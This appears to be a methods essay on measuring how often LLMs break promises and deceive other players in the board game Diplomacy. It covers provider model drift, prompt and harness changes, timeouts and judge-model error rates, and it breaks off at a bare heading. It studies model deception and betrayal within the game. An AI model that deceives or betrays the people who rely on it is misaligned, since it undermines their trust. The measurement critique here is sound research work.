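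They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Several involved models that Duffy and colleagues list, including grok-4, Llama-4-Maverick at one host and the date-stamped deepseek-r1-0528 at another. The suspected changes also included a free endpoint and its paid counterpart for Devstral-Small-2505, the predecessor of the July release on that list. Because copies of Devstral-Small play all six opponents in the benchmark, such a change could alter every game, whichever model is being tested.

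At the average rate, a study that used twelve endpoints for two months would have about an 82 per cent chance of at least one change, but the risk was uneven. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. Their true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (an approximate 95 per cent upper limit, calculated as 3 ÷ 6.9). There is also no way to confirm that the 37 changes were real. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

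A second audit, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), used a method that needs only the text of the replies, not the log probabilities. It followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch of the Mistral model, a rate of 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The two audits differ in their endpoints and thresholds, so the higher rate does not show that providers now change their models more often.

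### Why models should play in the same weeks

Suppose a team tests model A in March and model B in May, and both would break 40 per cent of their promises against the same opponents. In April, the company hosting the opponents changes its software. The opponents become pushier, and either model would now break 48 per cent of its promises against them. The team will report that B breaks its promises more often than A by eight percentage points. Playing 200 games with each model instead of 20 would only make this false difference look more certain.

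Interleaving the games prevents the error. If A and B alternate games from March to May, each plays half its games before the change and half after it, and both average 44 per cent. This also works when the change does not come at the midpoint. If a change of 8 points comes before the last quarter of each model's games, it raises both averages by 2 points and the difference is still zero.

For the twelve-model benchmark, the team could divide the work into 20 blocks, each with one game per model. It should shuffle the order within each block so that one model doesn't always play in the morning and another in the evening, when the servers are busier. The number of games and the cost stay the same, but the team needs access to every model from the start.

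Interleaving works less well when only one of the compared models changes. If A goes from 40 to 48 per cent halfway through and B stays at 40, the team will measure a gap of 4 points. This is wrong for both the old A, which matched B, and the new A, which is 8 points worse. B's steady results over the same weeks still suggest that A changed and the opponents did not. The team needs a separate test to date the change with any confidence.

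### A routine for detecting changes

The team needs a fixed set of prompts that it can send repeatedly. The following routine uses the sample size that Gao and colleagues tested.

1. Before the first game, choose 25 prompts, most of them copied from trial games, and freeze their text and settings. Send each one to every model ten times, including the model that plays the opponents and the judge model. Then repeat the whole exercise to get a second reference sample.
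2. Compare the two reference samples. If they already differ, find out why before starting.
3. Take a new sample after every five blocks, the last of them after the final game, and compare it with the first reference sample.
4. If they differ, take another sample the same day and compare it with the second reference sample. Treat the change as confirmed only if these differ too.
5. Apply a rule for discarding or splitting the data that the team wrote down before the first game.

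Each sample contains 250 replies per model, about as many calls as the tested model makes in one game. Capping replies at 50 tokens keeps the cost down, but reasoning models need a higher limit because they may use all 50 before writing any visible text.

The comparison is a two-sample test, which measures whether replies resemble others from their own batch more than they resemble replies from the other batch. Gao and colleagues define the similarity of two replies as the number of positions at which they have the same token. For text from an API they compare characters instead. Their statistic is

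D = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose Italy asks for support and the two old replies are both "I will support", while the two new ones are "I may support" and "I may hold". The old replies have the same word in three positions, and the new ones in two. An old reply and a new one match in 1.5 positions on average, so D is 3 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 2. If the model had not changed, D would be close to zero on average.

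To test whether a value of D could be due to chance, the software pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates D, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which D is at least as large as the original value. The four replies in the example can form two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value cannot be below one in three. The test becomes useful with 250 replies on each side. In simulations at the 5 per cent significance level, Gao and colleagues detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent.

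The second comparison in step 4 keeps false alarms rare. Four checks on each of twelve models make 48 tests, and at the 5 per cent level about 2.4 of them would raise an alarm by chance. If the confirming test uses a 1 per cent level and separate samples, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.024, but the routine will also miss more real changes.

A workable rule is to discard the five blocks in which a confirmed change happened, for every model, and to analyse the earlier and later blocks separately. If the check after block 5 finds no change but the one after block 10 does, the team drops blocks 6 to 10 and compares the gap between models in blocks 1 to 5 with the gap in blocks 11 to 20. Splitting is better than discarding everything before the change, because new wording does not always mean new behaviour. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between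 the distance D and the difference in accuracy. The team has to set the rule in advance so that it cannot keep whichever half supports its expectations.

More frequent checks would mean discarding fewer games, and the 2026 audit by Chauvin and colleagues offers a cheap way to run them. It uses border inputs, which are short prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the reply. Even a tiny change in the model tends to break the tie, so a model that returned both tokens at temperature 0 will usually return only one after it changes. The team collects 50 reference replies for each of five such prompts and then sends each prompt three times a day. Even hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. The method needs an API that accepts a very low temperature and shows the first token, and the researchers could find border inputs on only about three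 quarters of endpoints.

### What the routine misses

Periodic checks can miss a fault that begins and ends between them, or one that affects only a small share of replies. At the 0.8 per cent rate of early August 2025, about two of 250 test replies would have come from the wrong servers, too few to move the statistic. With sticky routing, a test session might have received no misrouted replies even if a game on the same day received many.

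The test prompts also cover only a small part of a game. A new safety filter might affect threats in a late negotiation but no opening messages, so the set should include some hostile exchanges and some very long prompts. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise repeated test prompts and answer them with the original model, or send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses both tactics.

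Small changes in precision or temperature are harder to detect than a different model. Gao and colleagues' test was much weaker when a provider had only halved the precision from 32 to 16 bits. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit designed to catch substituted models flagged 78 per cent of them but only 8 per cent of small temperature changes. Not flagging temperature changes is correct for that purpose, since the model is still the same, but it is a problem for a study of betrayal because temperature affects how often a model attacks an ally. If the harness leaves the temperature to the provider's default, a change in that default could alter the promise-breaking rate without the audit flagging it.

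## Changing prompts and changing game software

Even if a provider leaves a model unchanged, the model may play differently because its prompts have changed. This prompt drift can come from researchers editing the instructions between runs, or from programmers changing the harness, which changes the board description in every prompt. It can also arise during a game, when the models write diaries, goals and ratings that the harness copies into their later prompts.

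### Three rewrites of the instructions

In early games with the harness, the models ordered their units to hold too often to win. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times to make the models attack, and counted how many of Mistral-Small's orders were holds.

| Prompt | Main message | Holds |
|---|---|---:|
| Baseline | | 58.9% |
| V1 | Support your own attacks first and your allies' moves second | 45.8% |
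| V2 | Holds waste turns, and even failed attacks are useful | 40.8% |
| V3 | Holds never win, and every plan must include a capture | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the baseline prompts and 9 of 10 with the new V3 prompts. It also captured nearly twice as many supply centres with V3.

Ten games per prompt is a small sample. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a range for the true win rate that works for small samples, runs from 11 to 60 per cent for three wins and from 60 to 98 per cent for nine. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the prompt made no difference. Of the 184,756 ways to divide the 20 games into two groups of ten, 3,652 leave one group with three or fewer of the 12 wins, so p is about 0.02. The new prompt probably helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

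It is also unclear which part of the prompt helped. V3 combined aggressive language with numerical targets and more examples of support orders. Move orders succeeded more often with each version, and Mistral-Small's success with support orders rose by 18 per cent under V3. Some of the extra wins may therefore come from better-written orders rather than a greater willingness to attack.

Even the baseline prompts are hard to identify. Duffy and colleagues call the baseline instructions minimal, but say in their appendix that the prompts resulted from months of optimisation. The printed order instructions already include the line "Holds tend to be wasted orders", which is close to the message of V2, so the 58.9 per cent may come from an earlier version of the prompts.

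A new prompt can also change which model looks best. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) describes how an aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a strong one, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without special prompting. In its chart of 20-game results, Every put o3 first overall, but a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a longer context window was best on the basic prompts. Both rankings are legitimate, since models can be compared either as an ordinary user finds them or after coaching.

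### Why a betrayal rate needs a prompt beside it

These prompts improve a model's play, but they also change its reasons for keeping a promise. Suppose France has promised that its army in Burgundy will support England's move into Belgium. France also wants to attack Munich from the Ruhr, and the army in Burgundy can support only one of the two moves. V1 instructs the model to support its own attacks first, so a model that follows this instruction breaks its promise to England.

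V3 goes further by having the model fill in the line "Centers I will capture: (must be >0)". At the start of the game, 12 of the 34 centres have no owner, and players can take those without attacking anyone's centre. Once the players own all 34, every capture takes a centre from another player. If France has promised peace to all its neighbours, it can then complete the line only by planning to attack one of them or a player across the map.

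A promise-breaking rate depends on both the model and the prompt. If a model breaks 50 per cent of its promises under V3, it could be treacherous, obeying the researcher or both. Duffy and colleagues don't report how the rate changed from one version to the next, so the size of the prompt's effect is unknown. Someone could make a first estimate by coding the promises in the 20 Devstral-Small games.

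Researchers can also change players' incentives by changing the rules. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduced a variant in which players divide their effort between conquest and the welfare of their own people, and one player's gain need not be another's loss. Language models given instructions but no examples reached high total welfare but were easy to exploit. This result is consistent with reports of models scheming in ordinary Diplomacy, because the players had a different goal.

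### Changes inside the harness

A team can keep its written instructions fixed and still change the prompts by editing the code that fills them in. Duffy and colleagues measured such changes with saved-position replay, in which they ran one phase many times from a stored game state with Devstral-Small in all seven seats. Three changes raised the share of successful orders:

- adding a short list of legal moves that repeated information already in the prompt;
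- explaining support orders and giving 12 examples, which mostly improved moves, not supports;
- leaving out the history of earlier orders.

The last change, removing the order history, reduced errors because models tended to be influenced by orders from earlier rounds. In a study of alliances, it could also make the models look more forgiving. For example, the history shows a model that Germany attacked it last spring after promising peace. Without the history, the model learns this only if it wrote it down in its diary, so it may stay loyal to a player who has already betrayed it.

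Bugs in the game software can also affect play. The board description that Duffy and colleagues print for an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia as an unowned supply centre, although it isn't one on the standard map. Another sample, for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, omits Rumania from the nearest supply centres, although it is an adjacent one. These errors may be only in the paper's figures, not in the code. But if the harness did send the Italian text, it gave Italy a false reason to march to Austria's border, and so gave Austria a reason to distrust Italy. A programmer who corrected the error halfway through a study would change relations between the two powers without changing the instructions.

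The context template also gives the models some game settings as text, such as the year the game ends. If that year is 1925, the prompt for the final Fall phase shows that no one can retaliate later, which gives a model less reason to keep a promise. Moving the limit to 1930 would change both the length of the game and when a last-minute attack becomes safe.

Message limits affect how many promises a player can make. Softmax gives each player one public message and up to six private letters before a movement phase, which is enough to write to each opponent separately. The five-message limit in Every's public games leaves at least one opponent without a private message. Raw counts of promises or betrayals from the two games are therefore not comparable.

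The required reply format may also matter. In the harness, a negotiation reply must contain only structured message data, while the order call asks for full reasoning before the orders. A model without built-in reasoning therefore makes promises before it has analyzed the board in writing. Its analysis during the order call may then reveal that a promise was a bad idea. A reasoning model can analyze the board before answering either call, so comparing the two kinds of model under this format could overstate the difference in their honesty. A team could test this by letting every model reason before it negotiates and checking whether the difference shrinks.

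### Slow replies and default orders

The harness has a 30-second limit for replies. If a reply is still late after a retry, the harness replaces it with holds or silence, so server speed affects play on the board.

Suppose Turkey's model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and orders. A server that produces 60 tokens a second finishes in 25 seconds, but one that produces 40 takes 37.5 seconds and exceeds the time limit. If one order call in five is late, delays are independent and the harness retries once, both attempts fail 4 per cent of the time, or in about two of a game's 50 movement phases. If the delays instead come from busy periods lasting several minutes, the retry will usually be late too, and the number could approach ten.

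In each of those phases, the slow server leaves Turkey's units holding, so Turkey looks passive in the order counts and Italy doesn't get the support Turkey promised. A judge model that sees only the promise and the orders may call this a betrayal, which would make Turkey look unfaithful in the promise counts. When a negotiation reply is late, Italy gets no answer to its request for help and may rate Turkey lower in its next summary.

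Models that write long reasoning are most at risk from the limit. It evidently did not ruin o3's play, because o3 had the highest average score in the benchmark. But the average can't show whether a few late replies made it lose an ally.

A retry is also a new draw from the model. If Turkey first orders an illegal attack on Italy and then, on the retry, a legal support for Italy, the final orders make Turkey look like a loyal ally. The team should keep both the rejected and accepted replies, record how long each took, and mark every order that the harness supplied.

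Dropping all phases with default orders would probably remove some of the most informative ones, since models are likely to reason longest in complicated positions, which may also be where betrayal is most tempting. It is better to run trial games first and raise the time limit until even the slowest model rarely exceeds it. A longer wait matters little in a game without human players.

### Notes that enter later prompts

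Duffy explains that the models use their diaries to reflect on past moves and negotiations. Two games with identical instructions therefore soon have different prompts. If Italy writes "Turkey is unreliable" in its diary in 1902, the harness may include that sentence in Italy's prompt when Italy decides whether to attack Turkey in 1903.

One ambiguous message in 1902 could lower a model's rating of another player, and the low rating could produce ten game years of hostility. This is part of the game, because human players remember grudges too, but it becomes a problem when a researcher treats the later decisions as independent evidence of the model's character.

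Duffy and colleagues found that models mostly rate one another as neutral at the start and that the ratings move towards the extremes as the game goes on. Self-reinforcing notes would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary wars and alliances. In their persuasion study, Mistral-Small played six powers that began a phase with Turkey rated as an enemy, and another model played Turkey and tried to win them over. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had minimal success, so a stored rating may be hard to shift, at least for that small model within a single phase.

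Replaying a saved position could separate the effect of the notes from that of the position. A team would restore one position from 1908 and run it 60 times with the original diary and ratings, then 60 times with neutral ones. If Italy attacks Turkey in 45 of the first set and 20 of the second, the notes account for much of the hostility. Full games should keep the notes, since deleting them would create a different experiment, but the team needs to save each version of them.

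### What is known about small changes in wording

V1 to V3 changed the meaning of the instructions, so it is unsurprising that they changed the play. Changes that keep the same meaning can matter too. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that a prompt's formatting can greatly affect a model's accuracy. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), they recommended reporting results for a range of plausible formats. *Promptception* (2025) cites later work by He and colleagues in which formatting alone shifted performance by up to 40 per cent.

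Stronger models can also be sensitive to prompt wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a test of open models with reworded versions of the same request. Even high-performing models did much worse on their worst version, and it was often hard to predict which version that would be. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) summarises findings that paraphrased instructions can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, and that evaluations relying on a judge's subjective assessment are especially vulnerable on complex reasoning tasks. A Diplomacy team should therefore test the wording of its judge prompt as carefully as that of its player prompts.

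Most of this research uses short tasks, many of them with a correct answer. Studies of opinions and values may be a closer match for claims about loyalty. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* reports that answer order, labels and paraphrases can strongly affect models' replies to such surveys, which makes it difficult to read the scores as stable traits. But choosing a survey answer differs from keeping a promise over several turns. Nobody can infer from these studies how much a reworded Diplomacy prompt would raise the rate of broken promises.

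### Several equivalent prompts

A team can measure the effect of prompt wording by writing several prompts with the same meaning and dividing its games among them. The analysis then treats the prompt as a random factor, so the chosen prompts count as a sample of all the equivalent prompts that another researcher might have written.

The prompts must be equivalent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. In Diplomacy, "You win by owning 18 supply centres" could replace "Your goal is to control 18 supply centres". Replacing it with praise for draws would change the goal. V1 to V3 also fail this test, so a team should report them as separate conditions and not average them.

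For one game, the promise-breaking rate has five parts:

Rate = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + model–prompt interaction + game-to-game variation

The prompt effect raises or lowers the rate of every model equally. It cancels out when the team compares models under the same prompts. The interaction does not cancel, since it represents a wording that makes one model less faithful but not another. If I is the standard deviation of the interaction and G that of the game-to-game variation, the standard error of the gap between two models, the typical size of the error in that gap, is

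Standard error = √[2 × (I² ÷ number of prompts + G² ÷ number of games per model)]

The formula assumes equal numbers of games per prompt and independent effects. With invented values of 6 percentage points for I and 15 for G, it gives these results:

| Prompts | Games per prompt | Games per model | Standard error of the gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 9.7 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 6.1 points |
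| 20 | 1 | 20 | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 8.6 points |

Five prompts with four games each give a more precise comparison than 200 games with one prompt. If the team ran the 200 games and looked only at the variation between them, it would calculate a standard error of 1.5 points, but the actual standard error for a claim about equivalent prompts in general is 8.6 points.

As the table shows, a team can test five prompts without running more games by dividing the original 20 among them. Testing o3 would then still cost about $250, compared with $1,250 if the team ran all 20 games for each prompt. Someone would still have to write the variants and test that the harness can parse the replies to each.

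The drawback of dividing the games is that four games give little information about any one prompt, and one game gives even less. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single sample mixes the effect of the prompt with random variation and can make the prompt look more important than it is. The design with 20 prompts has the smallest standard error in the table, but it can't separate the interaction from the game-to-game variation. Five prompts with four games each allow a rough estimate of both.

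Replaying saved positions can give a better estimate at lower cost. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in test scores into parts due to the question, the altered prompt and the repeated run. In Diplomacy, a saved position can replace the question. A team could run five prompts ten times each on a dozen positions and use full games to check whether the differences persist. If the interaction is close to zero, one prompt is enough for the remaining games.

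### Freezing the prompts

The player prompts, judge prompts, harness code and settings should stay the same once the main games begin. Hashes make this easy to check. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different hash. If the team publishes the hashes before the first game and the files afterwards, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that they match.

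Hashing the instructions alone would miss a change in the code that fills in the board. To catch such a change, the team can hash the complete opening prompt for each of the seven seats and compare the hashes at the start of every game. Before anyone has sent a message or written a diary entry, France's prompt should be identical in every game that uses the same variant. If its hash changes in game 12, somebody has altered the harness or a setting. Later prompts will differ legitimately, so the team needs their full text, which can't be recovered from a hash.

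The full text of the prompts would also resolve contradictions in a published description. In the persuasion study, the persuading model plays Turkey in the main text but France in the appendix. A saved prompt would show which country the model played.

A team needs a separate set of games for writing prompts, which it leaves out of the results. Suppose it tries five prompts that all have a true win rate of 30 per cent and plays ten games with each. The chance that at least one prompt wins five or more games is 56 per cent. The team would then probably choose that prompt and report that it had raised the win rate from 30 to 50 per cent. A fresh set of games would usually reveal the mistake. Such selection can't plausibly explain Devstral-Small's nine wins, since a player with a true win rate of 30 per cent would win nine or more games out of ten only about once in 7,000 attempts.

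Every's team worked out many of its prompt changes on quick replays of single decisions. Replays like these and a few trial games can be used for tuning, with the full games kept for the test. The model used for tuning also matters. Duffy and colleagues refined the board description until a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish a game, and that description may suit small models better than large ones. To compare models on equal terms, a team can tune the prompts on a model outside the comparison or give every model the same number of tuning games.

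If the team finds a serious bug after the freeze, it can finish the study with the bug and disclose it, or fix the bug and restart the main games under a new version number. It should not combine games from before and after the fix, even if the change looks trivial.

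## How betrayal is defined and counted

Even with the same models, prompts and software, the rate of broken promises depends on what researchers count as a promise and as a breach. In its public games, Every wanted to see whether models would keep their word or use lies and deceit. These are separate questions, because a player can break a promise it meant to keep when making it, or lie without breaking any promise.

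### Four events that can count as betrayal

A false statement misdescribes the game. Germany might tell France "Italy has agreed to attack you" when the message log contains no such agreement. The log proves the statement false, but Germany's model may have confused two conversations. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic defines a lie more narrowly, as a statement that the model believes is false. Belief is hard to establish even for obvious bluffs. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which two models fight each other in a strategy game, 28 per cent of the losing side's endgame messages contained threats that the sender could not back up. The state of the game can show that a threat was empty, but not whether the sender knew it.

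A broken promise is a commitment to an action that the player then doesn't carry out. This definition doesn't depend on what the player believed or wanted, so researchers can apply it using only the messages and orders.

An attack on an ally may not break any promise, and counting such attacks requires a definition of "ally". The harness stores each player's ratings of the others, but two players often rate their relationship differently. Duffy and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated over 40 per cent of its relationships lower than the other player did, while Llama-4 Maverick gave the higher rating in 40 per cent of cases. GPT-4o could therefore attack a player that it rates as neutral but that rates it as an ally, and the attack would be a betrayal only by the other player's rating. Allies also sometimes agree to move into the same province so that neither takes it, which can look like an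 attack in the orders.

An insincere promise is one that the player does not intend to keep when making it. The player may still keep it. For example, Italy might promise support that it plans to withhold, then give the support after finding that doing so helps Italy too.

### Italy's failed support order

Suppose Italy has an army in Tyrolia and writes to France, "I will support your army in Burgundy when it attacks Munich." Italy's model then orders support for a French army in Paris, where there is none. The engine rejects the order, the retry contains the same mistake, and the harness enters a hold for the Italian army instead. France's attack on Munich fails because its strength of 1 only equals that of the German army there.

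| Event | Does it describe Italy's behaviour? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The forecast proved wrong, but Italy misstated no fact about the game | Message and state of the game |
| Broken promise | Yes by the final orders, no by the attempted ones | Message, rejected replies and final orders |
| Attack on an ally | No, the army stood still | Ratings or treaties, and orders |
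| Insincere promise | Apparently not, since Italy tried to help | Private plans and rejected replies |

As with a late reply, a judge model that receives only the promise and the final hold will probably label the promise as broken.

The benchmark's rates of rejected orders ranged from 6 to 14 per cent. At those rates, such errors could cause a model that always tried to keep its promises to break 6 to 14 per cent of them if each promise depended on one order, or 12 to 26 per cent if each depended on two (1 − 0.94² and 1 − 0.86²). Successful retries would lower these figures. But promised supports probably fail more often than the average order, because Duffy and colleagues found that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong.

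Errors can also make a model look loyal. If a model promises peace but then orders an illegal attack, the unit holds instead, and the promise is kept by accident. A model that often gives illegal orders will therefore tend to break promises of help and keep promises of peace.

Even legal support orders often fail. About half of the models' support orders succeeded, and the others typically failed because an attack cut the support, an enemy dislodged the unit, or the order was void, meaning legal but without effect. An order can be void because of what the partner did. For example, Italy might support France's attack from Burgundy to Munich as promised, but France might send that army to Belgium instead. A coding rule should therefore be based on what Italy ordered, not on whether France took Munich.

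### How the harness study tracks promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked promises in eight games for each of four models playing France: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Kimi-K2. Two instances of GPT-4o served as judges. One looked for promises, and the other compared them with the orders.

1. The finder reads France's messages, marks those that contain a promise and gives each promise a type and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The types are defence (non-aggression and protection), offence (joint attacks), neutrality (staying out of a conflict) and support (backing another player's units).
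2. If the finder reports several possible promises, the researchers keep the one with the highest confidence score.
3. The checker reads the next set of orders and decides whether France kept the promise. Attacking the other player, helping someone else attack and failing to act all count as breaches.

The promise-breaking rate is the number of broken promises divided by the number of promises checked.

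The finder's prompt counts conditional offers and sentences that begin with "Let's" or "We should" as promises. If France writes "We should take Munich together" and England refuses, France has no agreement to honour. But the finder may still record a promise of offence, and the checker may then count France's failure to attack as a breach.

Conditional offers also create a timing problem. Suppose France tells Italy, "If you leave Tyrolia this turn, I will pull back from Piedmont." France can't see whether Italy has complied until the current orders are resolved, so it can't be expected to pull back until the following phase. But the checker checks the promise against the current phase and may mark it as broken.

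The same rule can miss a delayed betrayal. In the game where Kimi-K2 invaded Italy after Italy had met its demands, the demands came in Fall 1906 and the invasion in Spring 1908, three movement phases later. The invasion would count as a broken promise only if Kimi-K2 had made Italy another promise in Spring 1908.

Keeping only the promise with the highest confidence score can miss other broken promises. If France promises England support and Italy peace in the same set of messages, and the finder gives the peace promise a higher score, abandoning England doesn't count toward France's betrayal rate. The score measures how clearly the text contains a promise, not how much the other player relies on it.

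The checker has no category for an honest mistake. It assigns each breach one of four contexts: under pressure, opportunistic, strategic, or chaotic. The chaotic context covers breaches "without strategic or verbal backing". The checker's printed prompt has slots for the promises and the actions that followed, but none for rejected orders or private plans. Italy's failed support would probably count as a chaotic betrayal.

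### Rates that depend on what a model promises

The average promise-breaking rate ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi-K2, though eight games per model may be too few to rule out chance. The next table gives the share of each type of promise that a model broke and, in brackets, that type's share of the model's total.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
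|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

All four models broke promises of offence and support much more often than promises of defence and neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have an emergent understanding of how promises limit their strategy, so they make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would restrict them most. Passive play and faulty orders would produce the same pattern, because a unit that holds keeps a promise not to attack but breaks a promise to attack or give support.

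By a rough calculation, a player that never attacks anyone could break promises at close to the models' actual rates. Suppose it makes the same promises as a model but orders every unit to hold, and that this keeps all its promises of defence and neutrality and breaks all its promises of offence and support. Its promise-breaking rate would then equal the combined share of offence and support promises, which is 43.5 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 43.3 for Qwen3, 40.4 for Mistral-Small and 56.3 for Kimi-K2. The models did more than hold, since they broke many promises of peace, but an overall rate of 40 or 50 per cent can't by itself distinguish treachery from inactivity.

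Two models that break each type of promise equally often can also have different overall betrayal rates if they make a different mix of promises. Suppose A and B both break 25 per cent of their neutrality promises and 75 per cent of their support promises. If 80 per cent of A's promises are neutrality promises and the rest are support promises, its overall rate is 35 per cent (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 75). If B makes equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 50 per cent.

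Researchers can remove this effect by applying the same mix of types to every model. The following rates come from multiplying each model's rate for each type by that type's share of the mix.

| Model | Own mix | Gemini-2.5-Flash's mix | Kimi-K2's mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 34.2% | 34.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3 | 44.2% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 46.2% | 47.5% | 54.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 51.2% | 48.4% | 51.2% |

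(Gemini-2.5-Flash's 34.2 per cent is a point below the published mean, perhaps because that mean gives each game equal weight and this calculation gives each promise equal weight.)

When the models' betrayal rates are recalculated with the same mix of promise types, the gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 shrinks from 17 points to 14 or 11, depending on the mix. Between a sixth and a third of the gap therefore comes from the kinds of promises they made. With Kimi-K2's mix, Mistral-Small has the highest rate instead of Kimi-K2. That change depends on Mistral-Small's 78.1 per cent rate for offence promises, which is uncertain because they made up only 5.4 per cent of its promises. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the lowest rate with every mix.

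Both kinds of rate are valid. The original rate shows how often a model's promises fail, which matters to an ally deciding whether to rely on one. A rate with a common mix is fairer for comparing how faithful the models are, because it doesn't penalise a model for offering help more often.

The measured rate of betrayal also depends on who receives the promises. The models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours than to other powers. France can't reach Turkey in 1901, so it can't break a promise of peace to Turkey that year, and a model that sends many such promises will look more faithful. A team should count only the promises that a power could have broken.

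### A judge that agrees with itself

To test the judging, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on 50 messages. The three versions agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With the published values, 0.5 = (0.84 − c) ÷ (1 − c), where c is the chance agreement, so c is 0.68. Two judges that labelled messages at random, but used each label as often as GPT-4o did, would therefore agree on 68 per cent of them.

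Chance agreement is this high because one label is much more common than the other. If two judges choose between two labels and each gives the more common one to a share q of the messages, they are expected to agree by chance on a share q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 when q is 0.8. If they agree on 84 per cent of messages at that q, both give the rarer label to 12 per cent, and each gives it alone to another 8 per cent. So when one judge uses the rarer label, the other agrees only 60 per cent of the time.

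The agreement score also depends on the statistic used. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* uses Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive than kappa to unbalanced labels. For two labels, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2q(1 − q), or 0.32 in this case, so the same 84 per cent agreement gives (0.84 − 0.32) ÷ 0.68, or about 0.76. A reader comparing one study's AC1 with another's kappa could mistake this difference in formula for a difference in quality.

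Whichever statistic is used, the test measures only GPT-4o's consistency with itself. All three versions have the same weights and presumably received the same prompt, so they probably make the same mistakes. If GPT-4o treats every "We should" as a promise at all three temperatures, the versions will give the same wrong label each time. But when two versions give opposite labels, one must be wrong, so 16 per cent disagreement means an average error rate of at least 8 per cent.

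Because the test used messages, it probably measured only how consistently GPT-4o finds promises, not how consistently the model decides whether players' orders matched them.

### How a judge's errors change the result

Two numbers describe the checker's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of broken promises that it labels as broken, and its specificity is the share of kept promises that it labels as kept. If p is the true promise-breaking rate, then

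Observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the checker's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and a model breaks 20 of its 100 promises. The checker correctly flags 18 of these and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 kept promises, so the observed rate is 26 per cent. If another model breaks 40 of its 100 promises, the checker correctly flags 36 and wrongly flags 6, so the observed rate is 42 per cent. The real gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 16.

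A checker with the same error rates for every model makes the models look more alike, but if its error rates vary by model, it can create a difference where there is none. Suppose A and B each break 30 per cent of their promises and the checker's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.9 for A but 0.7 for B, because B makes vaguer offers and more of its orders are illegal. The observed rate is 34 per cent for A (27 from broken promises plus 7 from false positives) and 48 per cent for B (27 plus 21). The 14-point gap comes entirely from the checker, so running more games would not remove it.

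This formula assumes the finder's list of promises is correct. If the finder misses one model's polite promises and counts another's vague suggestions as promises, the two models' rates will be based on different kinds of text, even if the checker makes no mistakes.

A team that knows the checker's error rates can reverse the formula:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

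To estimate the judge's error rates, people who know Diplomacy have to label a random sample of promises from each model, without seeing the model's name or the judge's answer. The sample can't be very small. If the judge correctly classifies 45 of 50 kept promises, its specificity could still be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.96 (a 95 per cent Wilson interval). Even if its sensitivity were known to be 0.9, an observed betrayal rate of 42 per cent could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 30 to 44 per cent.

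The judge's version matters for the same reason. If OpenAI pointed the gpt-4o alias at a new snapshot while a team was labelling its games, some models might get a stricter judge than others. The team can reduce this risk by finishing all the games first, then labelling them in random order with one dated snapshot. A later team with a new judge should relabel the old games too, which needs only the stored text and costs far less than replaying them.

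### Asking the players

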